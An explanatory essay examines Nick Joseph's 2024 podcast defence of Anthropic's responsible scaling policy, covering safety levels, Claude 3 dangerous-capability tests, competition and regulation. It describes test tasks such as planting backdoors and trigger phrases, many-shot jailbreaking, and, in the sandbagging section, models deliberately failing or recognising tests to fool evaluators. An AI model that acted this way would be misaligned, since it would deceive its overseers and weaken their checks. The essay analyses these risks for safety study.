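# Nick Joseph's defence of Anthropic's scaling strategy on the 80,000 Hours podcast

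## What policy was Nick Joseph defending, and from what position?

Nick Joseph is an AI researcher who in 2024 led pretraining at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building such a model, in which it learns to predict text. On 30 May 2024 he recorded an interview of about two and a half hours with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. He mostly answered questions about Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP), a voluntary commitment to test its models for dangerous abilities as they grew, and to hold back further training or release until it had adequate safeguards. Wiblin and the producer, Keiran Harris, published the interview on 22 August as episode 197, *Nick Joseph on whether Anthropic's AI safety policy is up to the task*.

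Joseph interned at GiveWell, which researches where donations do the most good, and planned an economics PhD on global poverty. People there told him to worry about superintelligent AI instead. He thought they were crazy and argued with them for a few years, but by his own account he lost every debate and eventually agreed with them. He then worked on computer vision at Vicarious, an AI company that had turned towards robotics, until 80,000 Hours, the interviewer's employer, pressed him to move into safety work. OpenAI rejected him twice before its safety team hired him. He spent eight months there, mostly studying models that write code, which scared him a little because such models are a first step towards AI that improves itself. When OpenAI's safety leads left, most of them to start Anthropic, he followed.

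Wiblin introduced Nick Joseph as one of Anthropic's original cofounders and its head of training. Joseph seems to have been a very early employee rather than a cofounder, since he said that he "went to join" Anthropic and called his colleague Tom Brown "one of the founders", which is not how a cofounder would normally talk. Joseph himself corrected the second title, explaining that he ran only pretraining and that other teams did the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Pretraining was still a large job, and he estimated that it took perhaps 99% of the computing power in many cases.

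He also told 80,000 Hours that the RSP was not his direct role. He had to work under it and help carry it out, but colleagues had designed it and knew the details better. His account is therefore better evidence of how the policy looked to a manager whose training runs it could stop than of its exact terms, and his summary differs from the written terms in a few places.

### Scaling

Scaling means making a model more capable by training it with more computing power, more data and usually more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Researchers at OpenAI, several of whom later founded Anthropic, measured how performance improved across small models up to GPT-2. The improvement was regular enough that they could predict how much a given increase in computing power would improve performance, which gave them the confidence to pay for GPT-3.

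Joseph complained that each time a scaled-up model gets much better, sceptics say the next scale-up won't help, and then it does. He offered two guesses about why this keeps happening. One is that the idea of scaling is unintuitive, because nobody educates a child by having them read the whole internet, and then more of it if that isn't enough. The other is that scaling is hard to do well, so a team that makes a mistake will see no improvement from extra compute and may take its own bug for a fundamental limit. He more or less admitted that a team whose model has stopped improving can't easily tell whether the cause is a bug or a fundamental limit.

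Wiblin raised the more careful doubt that models trained on human writing might slow down once they reach human level and have nobody left to copy. Joseph agreed that more pretraining data alone would not make a model superhuman at some tasks. He didn't know whether progress past that point would be slower or faster, since millions of copies of a human-level AI could do AI research.

All this seemed some way off in May 2024, when Joseph said Claude was pretty good at coding but still far from what a human software engineer could do. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate entry-level AI research, although it judged that the model could not.

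### The first responsible scaling policy

The first version of Anthropic's RSP took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), though Wiblin misremembered the date as October. Anthropic credited the idea to ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR. By the time of the interview, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks. Anthropic's policy covered only catastrophes, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model and impossible without it.

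The policy's structure comes from biosafety levels, which require a laboratory to take stricter precautions with Ebola than with a milder germ. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) pairs a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. Anthropic pointed out that the analogy fails at the higher ASLs, because nobody had yet built the models they were for, while the germs at the top biosafety level already exist.

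| Level | What a model at this level can do | What Anthropic must do to train or keep it | What Anthropic must do to release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could lead to catastrophe (a chess program, a language model from 2018) | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Show early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliably to be of practical use | Protect the weights (the model's parameters) from opportunistic thieves; test for signs of ASL-3 | Publish a model card, enforce a usage policy, train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen for misuse |
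| ASL-3 | Substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or act autonomously at a low level | Make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states; test for signs of ASL-4 | Pass expert red-teaming, monitor use automatically, patch weaknesses quickly |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Storage and release have separate requirements because a model can do harm before it has any customers. Joseph said that any restrictions a company places on its own use of a model are useless if someone steals the model and runs it without them.

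He explained the step from ASL-2 to ASL-3 through red lines, meaning abilities so dangerous that Anthropic should not train a model with them until the next level's safeguards are ready. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, his example was a model that makes it as easy for a non-expert as for an expert to make something that kills many people. For cyberattacks, it was a model that helps with a really large-scale attack. For autonomy, the line was whether a model could do tasks that are precursors to acting on its own, though he granted that this line was harder to work out.

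A test for the red line itself would come too late, because a positive result would mean the dangerous model already existed. So Anthropic used easier tests, which Joseph called yellow lines. It committed to running them after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training scale that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power), and also every three months. The gap between a yellow line and its red line is the safety buffer, which Anthropic aimed to set at a factor of six.

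The 2023 policy mentions neither red nor yellow lines and refers instead to "warning signs". Anthropic introduced red lines in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published ten days before the interview, and the new terms did not correspond exactly to the old ones. A LessWrong reader commenting under *Anthropic Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* was confused about whether the yellow lines were the old ASL-3 tests. The original policy's wording on autonomy was already unclear. It defined an ASL-3 model as one that passes half of a list of tasks, but an appendix described the same score as a cautious early warning. If the score defines the level, there is no buffer before a model reaches it. Joseph's reading, which sets the tests well short of the danger, is more sensible.

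A model's level depends on its underlying ability. Anthropic classed a model as ASL-3 if it could do the dangerous things straight away, or after extra training that cost less than 1% of the original training cost. Trained refusals don't lower a model's level, because anyone who stole the weights could probably remove them for a similar amount. Anthropic measured added risk against search engines and textbooks and left other companies' language models out of the baseline, so it couldn't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

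Refusals do matter at the point of release, when experts red-team the whole system with its filters on. They try as hard as they can to get the model to help with, say, a bioweapon. At ASL-3, Anthropic required them to fail and expected the red-teaming to take at least many dozens of hours on each topic. Each way of using the model needs its own round of red-teaming, and Joseph gave the example of adding vision.

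Most of ASL-2 overlapped with commitments that Anthropic and other companies had made to the White House in July 2023, and Joseph described it as standard industry practice. ASL-3 security was much more demanding, and by May 2024 about 8% of Anthropic's employees were doing security-adjacent work. Joseph would not guess when a model would need ASL-3 security. According to *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic applied the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 about a year later as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model required them.

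Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 undefined. It promised to define the level, with tests, before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and to define each later level in the same way before training a model at the level below. If the ASL-3 tests triggered before the ASL-4 definition was finished, training would have to wait. Its early guesses at ASL-4 included a model that could copy itself and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely, and one whose weights would give a malicious AI programme a massive boost. Eight months later, Joseph offered only tentative examples and said that the company was still discussing it. He defended the delay by recalling old predictions, such as the belief that an AI that solved chess would be as smart as a human, and argued that the closer you get to an ability, the better you can say what would be dangerous about it. That is a fair point about tests, but the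 delay also meant that in 2024 outsiders had only a sketch of what Anthropic would do about the models that worried it most.

### Claude 3 and the three outcomes

Claude 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the whole process. Joseph did not run the tests, but he had to plan around them because they took place partway through training and a bad result could have stopped the run. He described them to Wiblin in outline, and Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* gives the thresholds and scores. The company tested a version of Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, that refused less often than the version it sold.

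For autonomy there were five tasks, each of them meant to take a human specialist two to eight hours:

- hide a back door in Flask, a popular tool for building websites
- retrain an open-source language model so that a secret phrase sets off harmful behaviour
- steal access keys by exploiting a flaw in a database
- build a fake copy of Anthropic's own service that collects customers' keys
- write a worm that spreads to undefended machines

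The model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would have triggered the warning. Opus failed at least three. On the retraining task, it set up the open-source model and trained a smaller one, then got stuck debugging a job spread over several processors. It passed a simplified version of the fake-service task. Anthropic judged this clearly below the threshold, and the failures do sound basic, since the model gave up, made things up and couldn't fix its own errors. Still, Opus may have passed two tasks, and a third pass would have triggered the warning.

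On biology, Joseph mentioned multiple-choice questions and a trial that compared people using Claude with people using a search engine. The warning would have come if people below expert level had gained more than 25% in accuracy over Google alone, or if Opus had beaten the older Claude 2.1 by 25% on either of two question sets. Neither happened. People using the model without safeguards were slightly more accurate and somewhat faster than the searchers, and people using it with safeguards did no better. Opus did worse than Claude 2.1 on some tests of biological design, which Anthropic took as a sign that its testers had probably not drawn out everything the model could do (under-elicitation).

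The company also tested hacking ability. Opus scored 30% on one task that involved finding a flaw in software, but it needed substantial hints, and the security experts who read the transcripts were not worried.

Anthropic therefore classed every Claude 3 model as ASL-2, while conceding that the results did not fully rule out risk. Joseph had partly found the exercise "kind of silly" because Claude 3 was only slightly better than GPT-4, which had been out for a long time without causing a catastrophe. He valued the tests mainly as practice for a time when mistakes would do more harm. The comparison with GPT-4 is probably better evidence than the tests that Claude 3 was safe, because Anthropic was still working out how to run them, but no such comparison will exist for a model well ahead of everything already released.

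Joseph described three possible outcomes if Opus had passed three of the five autonomy tasks. Anthropic might examine the model, find it plainly incapable of the red-line danger and conclude that the test was bad, in which case it would go to the board and create a better one. Or the model might really be dangerous, and the company would turn on the ASL-3 precautions. Or Anthropic might not be ready, in which case it should stop training if it could not secure the model, and keep the model from customers if it could not release it safely.

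Anthropic's written 2023 procedure was a little stricter than Joseph's account of it. If ASL-3 security was already in place, the company could activate it and continue. If not, it had to pause before working out whether the test was at fault. Joseph described the buffer as time to work that out, and hoped to be ready enough to avoid a pause. The order matters because a company that keeps training while it argues about a test has a reason to find fault with the test. Anthropic also planned for a case that Joseph expected the buffer to prevent, in which a model had already passed the next level's threshold during training. Staff would lock down the weights immediately, and executives would decide whether to delete them.

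Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, describes the company's commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the RSP. Anthropic allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, but otherwise promised to manage its plans and finances so that it would be able to pause.

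## Why build frontier models at all if they may be dangerous?

Joseph acknowledged on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it is natural to ask why a company trains models that it thinks may become really dangerous. He gave about half a dozen arguments in reply during the interview, some of them in passing, and they support different parts of what Anthropic does. For instance, an argument for training a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) isn't automatically an argument for selling it.

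### Waiting for evidence

Joseph argued that people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on a rule. If tests show that a model can do some dangerous thing, its developer must take certain precautions. Someone who expects danger next year can accept this, and so can someone who never expects it, because they think the precautions will never be required. Joseph expected such a rule to win more support than requiring precautions now. He added that if you impose many precautions on harmless models, you lose the benefits of using them and people think you are crazy.

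Wiblin asked whether any sceptics had changed their minds. Joseph said that some still saw no point in even thinking about the subject, but noted that OpenAI and Google had adopted similar policies. The rule's appeal was that it could win over people who weren't already worried about extinction. The two companies' policies are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already warned publicly about that risk.

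In 2024 he used similar reasoning to argue against a pause. He thought that not everyone would stop, because the benefits of AI products were obvious and the catastrophic risks weren't. Only the most careful companies would pause, and the others would keep building frontier models. He thought a pause might be needed later, and he wanted to be able to show governments and rivals test results that revealed a dangerous ability, along with a record of the safeguards Anthropic had tried and how they had failed.

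Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, told Wiblin earlier that year in 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* that the chance of everyone pausing within six months was practically nil. He and Joseph agreed on that forecast, but Mowshowitz thought people should argue for a pause anyway. He reasoned that in a crisis governments turn to blunt measures that somebody has already worked out and discussed, so the groundwork has to come years earlier. This seems right about governments, and Joseph's argument doesn't really answer it, because the danger that only careful companies will stop is a reason not to pause alone, rather than a reason to avoid asking for a pause that binds everyone.

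Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, had imagined a single threshold at which the danger would be clear enough to persuade others and still early enough to act on. By February 2026 he thought this had been a mistake. Anthropic had turned on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, it still lacked the compelling evidence of high risk that Joseph's case for a later pause depends on.

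### Safety teams with a deadline

Joseph also liked the policy because it puts safety teams under the same pressure as product teams. If a model reaches ASL-3 and the safeguards don't work, Anthropic can't sell it, so the company's revenue depends on the people who build the safeguards. They are judged by whether they succeed, not by how much they spend or how hard they try. Someone from a safety team asked him about once a week when ASL-3 would arrive, because their deadline depended on a model's abilities rather than a date. He cited the 8% of staff who worked on security as a sign of effort, though headcount is the kind of input measure he had praised the policy for avoiding.

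Anthropic's chief executive had recommended the same approach to other companies in November 2023, in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. He advised them to turn their safety policies into product requirements, so that a missed safety deadline would delay training and sales. He said this approach had forced Anthropic's security, red-teaming and interpretability teams to hire much faster.

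Karnofsky gave better evidence in 2026 that the pressure works. He believes that without something like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant as they are to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) on chemical and biological weapons. The work meant running filters in the live product, dealing with customers the filters wrongly blocked, and getting partner companies to run the same filters. It also needed help from many people who had other priorities. Karnofsky has a personal stake in Anthropic, as an employee who is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

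Karnofsky also acknowledged where the pressure had gone wrong. Staff understood the policy's later levels to require defences against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well need such defences within two years, but Karnofsky saw no way to build them that fast without a pause or something close to it. He thought this distorted the company's assessment of risk. A team that can't build a safeguard can still unblock a release by arguing that the model doesn't need it. Karnofsky concluded that this sort of pressure works best when the target is ambitious but achievable. That limits Joseph's argument, because the most dangerous models will probably need the safeguards that are hardest to build.

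### Research, and the people who do the training

Some safety research is only possible on frontier models. Joseph's example was many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a very long prompt with examples until the model goes along with a harmful request. Anthropic's researchers could only study it because they had models that accept very long prompts. He also described interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Anthropic's team had started with single-layer toy models and worked up to a model that customers were using. In that model they found, among other things, a feature that tracked errors or weaknesses in code, and changing it changed the code the model wrote. For these reasons he did not see safety and capabilities as separate efforts racing each other.

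Wiblin asked why Anthropic should train Claude 4 when researchers still had plenty to learn from Claude 2 and Claude 3. Joseph agreed that there was plenty left to do, but he expected researchers to get better at choosing what to work on as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks, came closer. He thought they would choose best in the last year before AGI, when they would have the least time to do the work. Some work also had to start early because each step depends on the one before.

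Mowshowitz had already mocked people who say both that safety research can't progress without better models and that it is progressing well. Joseph didn't quite hold both positions, since he claimed only that later work would be better targeted. His reply is a reason to have frontier models when AGI is near, but not to bring AGI nearer or to sell the models. If it could find the money, a company could do all of this research on frontier models that it trained but never released.

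Mowshowitz mainly objected to people taking capabilities jobs at AI companies, meaning jobs that make the models more powerful. He told 80,000 Hours that people who worry about extinction can reasonably take a real safety job at one of these companies, but not a capabilities job. He guessed that only hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, were advancing the frontier, and he urged listeners not to join them. He rejected the argument that such a job builds skills and influence for later, because he thought years inside a company change most people. He made a partial exception for Anthropic, for people who looked into it carefully first and would quit if the company asked them to do something harmful.

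This applied rather directly to Joseph, whose job was to train such models. He mostly agreed about building a career for later. Perhaps tens of people worked on large language models in 2021, and thousands did by 2024, so he thought he could probably have had more impact earlier, when he knew less. In his view, someone who expects AGI in five years shouldn't spend two of them preparing.

Joseph was less convinced that work on capabilities does harm, although he admitted that it might speed up something dangerous. He advised job candidates to ask a company how its work on capabilities leads to a better outcome, to ask safety researchers inside and outside the company the same question, and to check the company's record and governance.

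An episode shortly before the launch of Claude 3 Opus helped persuade Joseph that he was "maybe not doing evil". Several things had gone wrong, and his team had nobody free for one critical research project, so he asked Ethan Perez, one of Anthropic's safety leads, to help. Perez and most of his team, who were at an offsite meeting in the woods, spent the next two weeks on the problem. Joseph took this as a sign that the safety team also wanted Anthropic to stay at the frontier.

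No doubt they did think so, but people who thought otherwise would be unlikely to work at Anthropic, so their agreement tells an outsider fairly little. The safety researchers in the story also spent two weeks on capabilities work, and Mowshowitz had approved only of safety jobs that don't turn into capabilities work.

### If Anthropic vanished

Wiblin raised the worry that Anthropic makes the race worse by competing in it. Joseph accepted that it had some effect but said he didn't know how large. He thought the effect had mattered more before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when few people outside the field were paying attention to AI. Since then, he thought, commercial pressure had been so strong that one more competitor added little.

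Joseph suggested imagining that Anthropic dissolved and its staff went to work for the other companies. He didn't expect those companies to slow down and become much more cautious. If he did expect that, he said, "we're probably doing something wrong". He weighed the harm of competing against Anthropic's safety research, its policy work and the benefits to its users, but conceded that nobody can really add all this up.

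As a guess about 2024, this is plausible. Karnofsky thought in 2026 that some companies just behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But the thought experiment leaves out what Anthropic's founders did earlier. Several of them had built GPT-3 at OpenAI. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei pushed to train it on ten thousand of the most powerful chips then available, all at once, while some colleagues argued for a more gradual approach. Hao also reports that GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models. None of this shows that closing Anthropic in 2024 would have helped, and the GPT-3 work came before the company existed. But it does make "somebody else would have done it anyway" less convincing as a general rule, because it isn't clear that anybody else would have built a model like GPT-3 as early as 2020.

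Joseph's argument also depends on Anthropic adding little competitive pressure while having considerable influence as an example. These can both be true, since one more company in a crowded race may add little pressure, while the first to publish a safety policy may change what everyone expects of the rest. But both estimates favour Anthropic, where Joseph is a manager, and he offered no evidence for the size of either effect.

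### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

Wiblin read out a question from someone on Twitter who accused Anthropic of already breaking an informal commitment not to push the frontier forward. He then asked how the company could go about dropping the RSP. Joseph answered the question about the RSP, and neither of them returned to the accusation.

The belief in such a commitment came from people who had spoken to Amodei. Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away thinking the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, talked to Amodei in October 2022 and got a more detailed version, in which Anthropic would build the strongest models for research but release only second-best ones, and wait for somebody else to go first. Claude 1 and Claude 2 fitted this version, but Anthropic itself presented Claude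 3 Opus as an advance on the frontier.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said he had basically never heard of any such promise before Claude 3 came out. Senior staff had talked about being careful over when to release models, but it had always been clear to him that this was a strategy and not a commitment. He thought the rest was an honest misunderstanding that grew as people repeated it.

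In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and begun to deploy it only once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic was describing what it had done, and no written promise seems to have come to light. But Moskovitz and Branwen had both heard from Amodei directly, so their belief that there was a promise can't be explained by rumour. Perhaps they took Amodei's description of a strategy as a commitment. If so, the company had little reason to correct an impression that made it look good.

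The old strategy matters more to Joseph's case than whether anyone promised to keep it. It would have given safety researchers frontier models to work with while putting much less pressure on rivals. By 2024 Anthropic was competing openly. Apart from the money, the main possible justification for that is the hope of influencing other companies and governments.

### The race to the top

Anthropic calls this hope a "race to the top". Joseph does not seem to have used the phrase in the interview, but the company's leaders often do. When Anthropic announced the RSP in September 2023, it hoped that other frontier companies would adopt the same standard, so that competition would push them all to solve safety problems. Two months later, Amodei told the British summit that he wanted companies and countries to build on each other's ideas in the same way. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely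 on* lists igniting such a race among the company's values, and in TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei argued that the way Anthropic competes in the market could start one.

Three of Joseph's arguments express the idea. He wanted commercial pressure to encourage safety work, Anthropic to show rivals that a frontier company can still put safety first, and policymakers to learn from what the companies had tried. His points about pausing, research and a world without Anthropic do not depend on rivals copying Anthropic.

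Wiblin worried that good safety methods might stay inside Anthropic while another company built the most capable models. Joseph replied that Anthropic publishes its safety research and wants others to reproduce it. He thought an outsider could reproduce many AI papers in about a week, though the interpretability team had held back the details of its production model. He also said that rivals would have a strong reason to want these methods if they had policies like the RSP, or if regulation required safeguards.

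Some rivals did follow. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework about a week before the interview. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, thought Anthropic's example seemed to have inspired them. He reposted the interview in September 2024 as *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with Nick Joseph, from the 80,000 Hours Podcast*, and in his introduction he praised Anthropic for thinking hard about the risks and being candid about its uncertainty. He had once joined a workshop where Anthropic staff discussed a draft of the policy, so he wasn't a detached reviewer. He noted that xAI was reportedly working on a policy but that Meta, as far as he knew, had none, and he wanted a law requiring every frontier developer to publish a detailed safety plan.

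Meta published a policy in February 2025, and xAI published a draft the same month. Anthropic's example may have contributed, but so did governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had promised to publish such policies by the next summit, in February 2025. Dubach (2026) makes the general point in *Two Anthropics* that similar policies at rival companies don't prove that Anthropic caused them, because shared regulatory pressure could explain the resemblance. The two explanations may overlap, since governments could have taken the idea from Anthropic.

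An Nvidia spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Anthropic was lobbying for regulation that would hurt open-source developers, and that this was not a race to the top. Nvidia had a commercial interest in the dispute, since it sells AI chips and Anthropic wants strict controls on exporting them. Still, the complaint shows that a rival can take a call for higher standards as an attack on its business.

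### From company policy to law

Joseph said the RSP was no substitute for regulation, if only because some companies would never have one. He hoped policymakers would look at what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had tried, read their reports on how it went, and write better rules. Amodei had called such policies a prototype for regulation.

Anthropic hoped its policy would lead to regulation, but the early signs were poor. Labenz was speaking a few days before California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to decide on SB 1047, a frontier-model safety bill, which he vetoed. Anthropic had itself lobbied to stop the state from enforcing the bill before any harm had occurred, which is awkward given that hope. In 2025, however, California passed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, and New York passed the RAISE Act. Both laws require large developers to have a safety framework and follow it. The European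 Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with its AI Act, goes further on paper, because signatories promise to develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable.

Karnofsky counted this as a partial success. He wrote in 2026 that a requirement to have something like an RSP made up a substantial part of the most promising regulation, but he didn't think governments had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. One reader cited the European code as a counterexample. The code has the right form, but the company first decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, so how much the code restrains companies depends on how strictly the EU checks those decisions.

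Experience also changed Karnofsky's view of the race to the top. He had once expected companies to compete over the wording of their policies, and that wording to make them behave better regardless of what else was happening. He now expects many companies to adopt policies, a few with committed employees to do good things in the spirit of those policies, and the others to then feel pressure to match whatever is visible. He also thinks governments find it much easier to require something that companies already do. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

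This version is more modest and probably more realistic. It also gives Anthropic's staff more of the credit if things go well and makes outsiders more dependent on them. Critics of the 2026 revision, which removed Anthropic's commitment to pause, pointed out that a company can also set a bad example. If no company promises to show that its risks are low before it goes ahead, making no such promise becomes the industry standard. Anyone who believes Anthropic's good example influenced its rivals should expect this one to influence them too.

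## Can the tests show danger in time, and who should judge them?

Wiblin asked why the RSP might improve safety less than Joseph hoped. Joseph said he worried most about under-elicitation, meaning that testers miss an ability the model has. He also worried about risks that nobody at Anthropic had foreseen, or that turned up earlier than the company expected. Either problem would defeat the policy before its safeguards took effect, because an ability that no test detects doesn't trigger them.

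### Drawing out what a model can do

A language model's test score depends a good deal on how the tester uses the model. A model may fail a task when given only a bare instruction but succeed with better software tools, a better prompt or extra training on similar problems. In the first RSP, Anthropic promised to use the best techniques it knew and to train the model on tasks resembling those in the autonomy test. It would spend up to about $1,000 on each attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. Someone would then read the record of the failures to check whether the setup, rather than the model, was at fault.

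Joseph also explained why a low pass mark makes sense. Once a model succeeds occasionally, its trainers can reward the successes and make them more frequent, so raising the success rate from 10% to 70% is often easier than raising it from 0% to 10%. But even a low pass mark would miss a model that scores zero because nobody has found the right way to ask it.

Joseph quoted the saying "No negative result is final", because a better researcher may succeed where the last one failed. Anthropic made a similar concession in 2023, writing that nobody could yet establish the true upper limit of a generative model's abilities. If the company discovered that a model already on sale could pass the danger tests after all, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the safety buffer would usually let it keep the model running for existing customers.

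Joseph thought elicitation had to happen mostly inside the company, because it works better with access to training. But he said anyone could think up a new threat or write a test for one, and that busy companies would find it easy to run a ready-made test.

Anthropic's list of threats has changed a good deal. In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, researchers at the policy institute GovAI, describes further changes made in February 2026. Anthropic added the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems might sabotage the training of its successors, and it removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations. Anthropic's 2023 sketch of ASL-4 had touched on both AI research and models that undermine safety measures, but the company's first set of tests covered neither, which gives Joseph's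 worry some support.

### Models that fail on purpose

Wiblin raised a worse possibility, called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A capable model might do this if it worked out that a good score would lead its developers to restrict or delete it.

Joseph hoped to set the tests early enough that less capable models would try to deceive the testers and fail. Anthropic would then know to stop before it trained a model that could succeed. He told 80,000 Hours that this wasn't certain, and that a sudden jump in ability could defeat it. The plan also depends on models trying to deceive before they are good at it. A model that could judge its own chances might behave well until it expected to succeed, in which case the testers would never see a failed attempt.

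Wiblin wondered whether training could make a model reveal a hidden ability, by rewarding the answers that showed the most willingness to help. Joseph was confident that this would remove trained refusals, but he didn't know whether it would work on a model that was trying to trick its testers. He said researchers can also give a model a scratchpad for notes, hide the notes from the system that scores its answers, and read them for signs of a plan to deceive. They might also use interpretability to find the deception inside the model. As of 2024, researchers had tried scratchpads only on models without catastrophic abilities, and Joseph expected to need much more robust tools.

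In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside researchers reported that some models remarked during a test that they were probably being tested. In some experiments, models deliberately gave wrong answers after reading that a high score would count against them. By July 2026, Anthropic was warning that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It gave this as a reason it couldn't guarantee it would always meet its own recommended standard against sabotage.

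A model that recognises a test may still try its hardest instead of sandbagging, but recognising the test makes its good behaviour less informative. Joseph was right that researchers would catch some models doing this early. He had also hoped Anthropic would know from such a discovery when to stop, but Anthropic and its rivals went on to train stronger models.

### How wide was the safety buffer?

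In the first RSP, Anthropic measured both the fourfold interval between tests and the sixfold safety buffer in effective compute. It tracked effective compute through the model's error in predicting text.

Suppose a model reaches the yellow line at an effective compute of 1 and the red line at 6. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just before it gets to 1 and finds nothing alarming. The next test comes at 4, when the model is well past the yellow line and would reach the red one with only 1.5 times as much effective compute (6 ÷ 4).

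Now suppose the testers have missed something, and the model can do what they would expect from twice as much effective compute. It crosses the red line when its measured effective compute is only 3, before the next test at 4. By that test, its abilities are those they would expect at 8. In general, a model whose abilities are underestimated by a factor *u* reaches the next test without crossing the red line only if 4*u* is less than 6.

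Anthropic also planned to test every three months, which might catch the model sooner. But it intended the margin to let training continue during the tests, so not all of the 1.5 was available for mistakes. It suggested that higher levels might need a test at every doubling, which would raise the margin to 3.

Wiblin told Joseph that Zvi Mowshowitz had objected that the buffer was too small. A model could accidentally end up well past the red line if testers had failed to draw out its full abilities, or if it suddenly improved, since models can go from fairly bad to quite good at a particular task surprisingly quickly even while improving smoothly overall. If that happened, the company would have to decide whether to delete a model that had been expensive to train. Wiblin had heard a figure of perhaps $100 million for a frontier model.

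Joseph called the size of the buffer a judgement call. He couldn't give the sizes of the jumps between models because they were confidential, but he disclosed that the jump from Claude 2 to Claude 3 was bigger than the gap the policy allowed. He meant this as reassurance, since Anthropic had tested Claude 3 partway through training instead of leaving the whole jump unchecked.

The disclosure is reassuring about Claude 3, but it also shows how much depended on those tests during training. If Joseph meant the whole buffer, a single new generation could take a model from below the yellow line to beyond the red one. Anthropic had acknowledged that a half-trained model may do worse than the finished one because it hasn't been through all its fine-tuning, and planned some extra fine-tuning to compensate. Even so, the tests during training were the most likely to underestimate a model, and they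 were the ones needed to detect fast improvement.

Joseph also admitted that Anthropic didn't really know how far apart the yellow and red lines were in effective compute, so the planned margin of 1.5 had not been measured. The clearest sign that the buffer was too small would be if one model stayed below the yellow line and its successor went past the red one. He granted that by then the failure would already have happened, though he expected to notice smaller overshoots first.

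Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, explaining in the policy's changelog that the science of testing was not mature enough to set the size of the buffer. It also began testing every six months instead of every three, because such frequent testing had left teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. And it decided that the autonomous abilities it had been testing for did not require ASL-3 safeguards after all, which suggests Joseph was right to describe the autonomy tests as conservative. Mowshowitz's complaint was reasonable too, although the size of a wider buffer would also have been guesswork.

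### What counts as unlikely?

Wiblin complained that the first RSP was full of words that a company could interpret as it liked. For instance, ASL-3 security had to make theft by non-state attackers "unlikely", and one sign of an ASL-3 model was that access to it would "substantially" increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. He worried about how people would read such words when a lot of money was at stake.

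Joseph told 80,000 Hours that the criticism was valid and that the policy relied on staff to interpret it in good faith. He pointed to checks including whistleblower protection, public discussion, and an internal team that made sure staff had done the tests properly. He wanted the wording to become more concrete over time. But if Anthropic specified something precisely and got it wrong, it would have to change the policy, which could damage its credibility.

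Wiblin suggested stating the risk as a percentage, as he believed engineers do for mechanical failures in aircraft. Joseph found probabilities very useful in conversation, because "a 20% chance" is far more informative than "probably not". But he thought most people assume a number comes from a calculation. Anthropic had no data on, say, a thousand governments' attempts to steal its weights from which to calculate a success rate. It would be relying on its security experts' judgement, and would often have no clear answer if people asked how it knew that a risk was below some percentage.

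*Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, nevertheless tentatively suggests that companies set their ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower than their ASL-4 threshold. If a company chose a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 for ASL-4, a model would reach ASL-3 at 1 in a million. These figures describe the risk before any safeguards, so they sort models rather than limit the danger the public would face. Joseph's objection seems right here, because it is hard to see how anyone could tell a one-in-a-million model from a one-in-a-hundred-thousand one.

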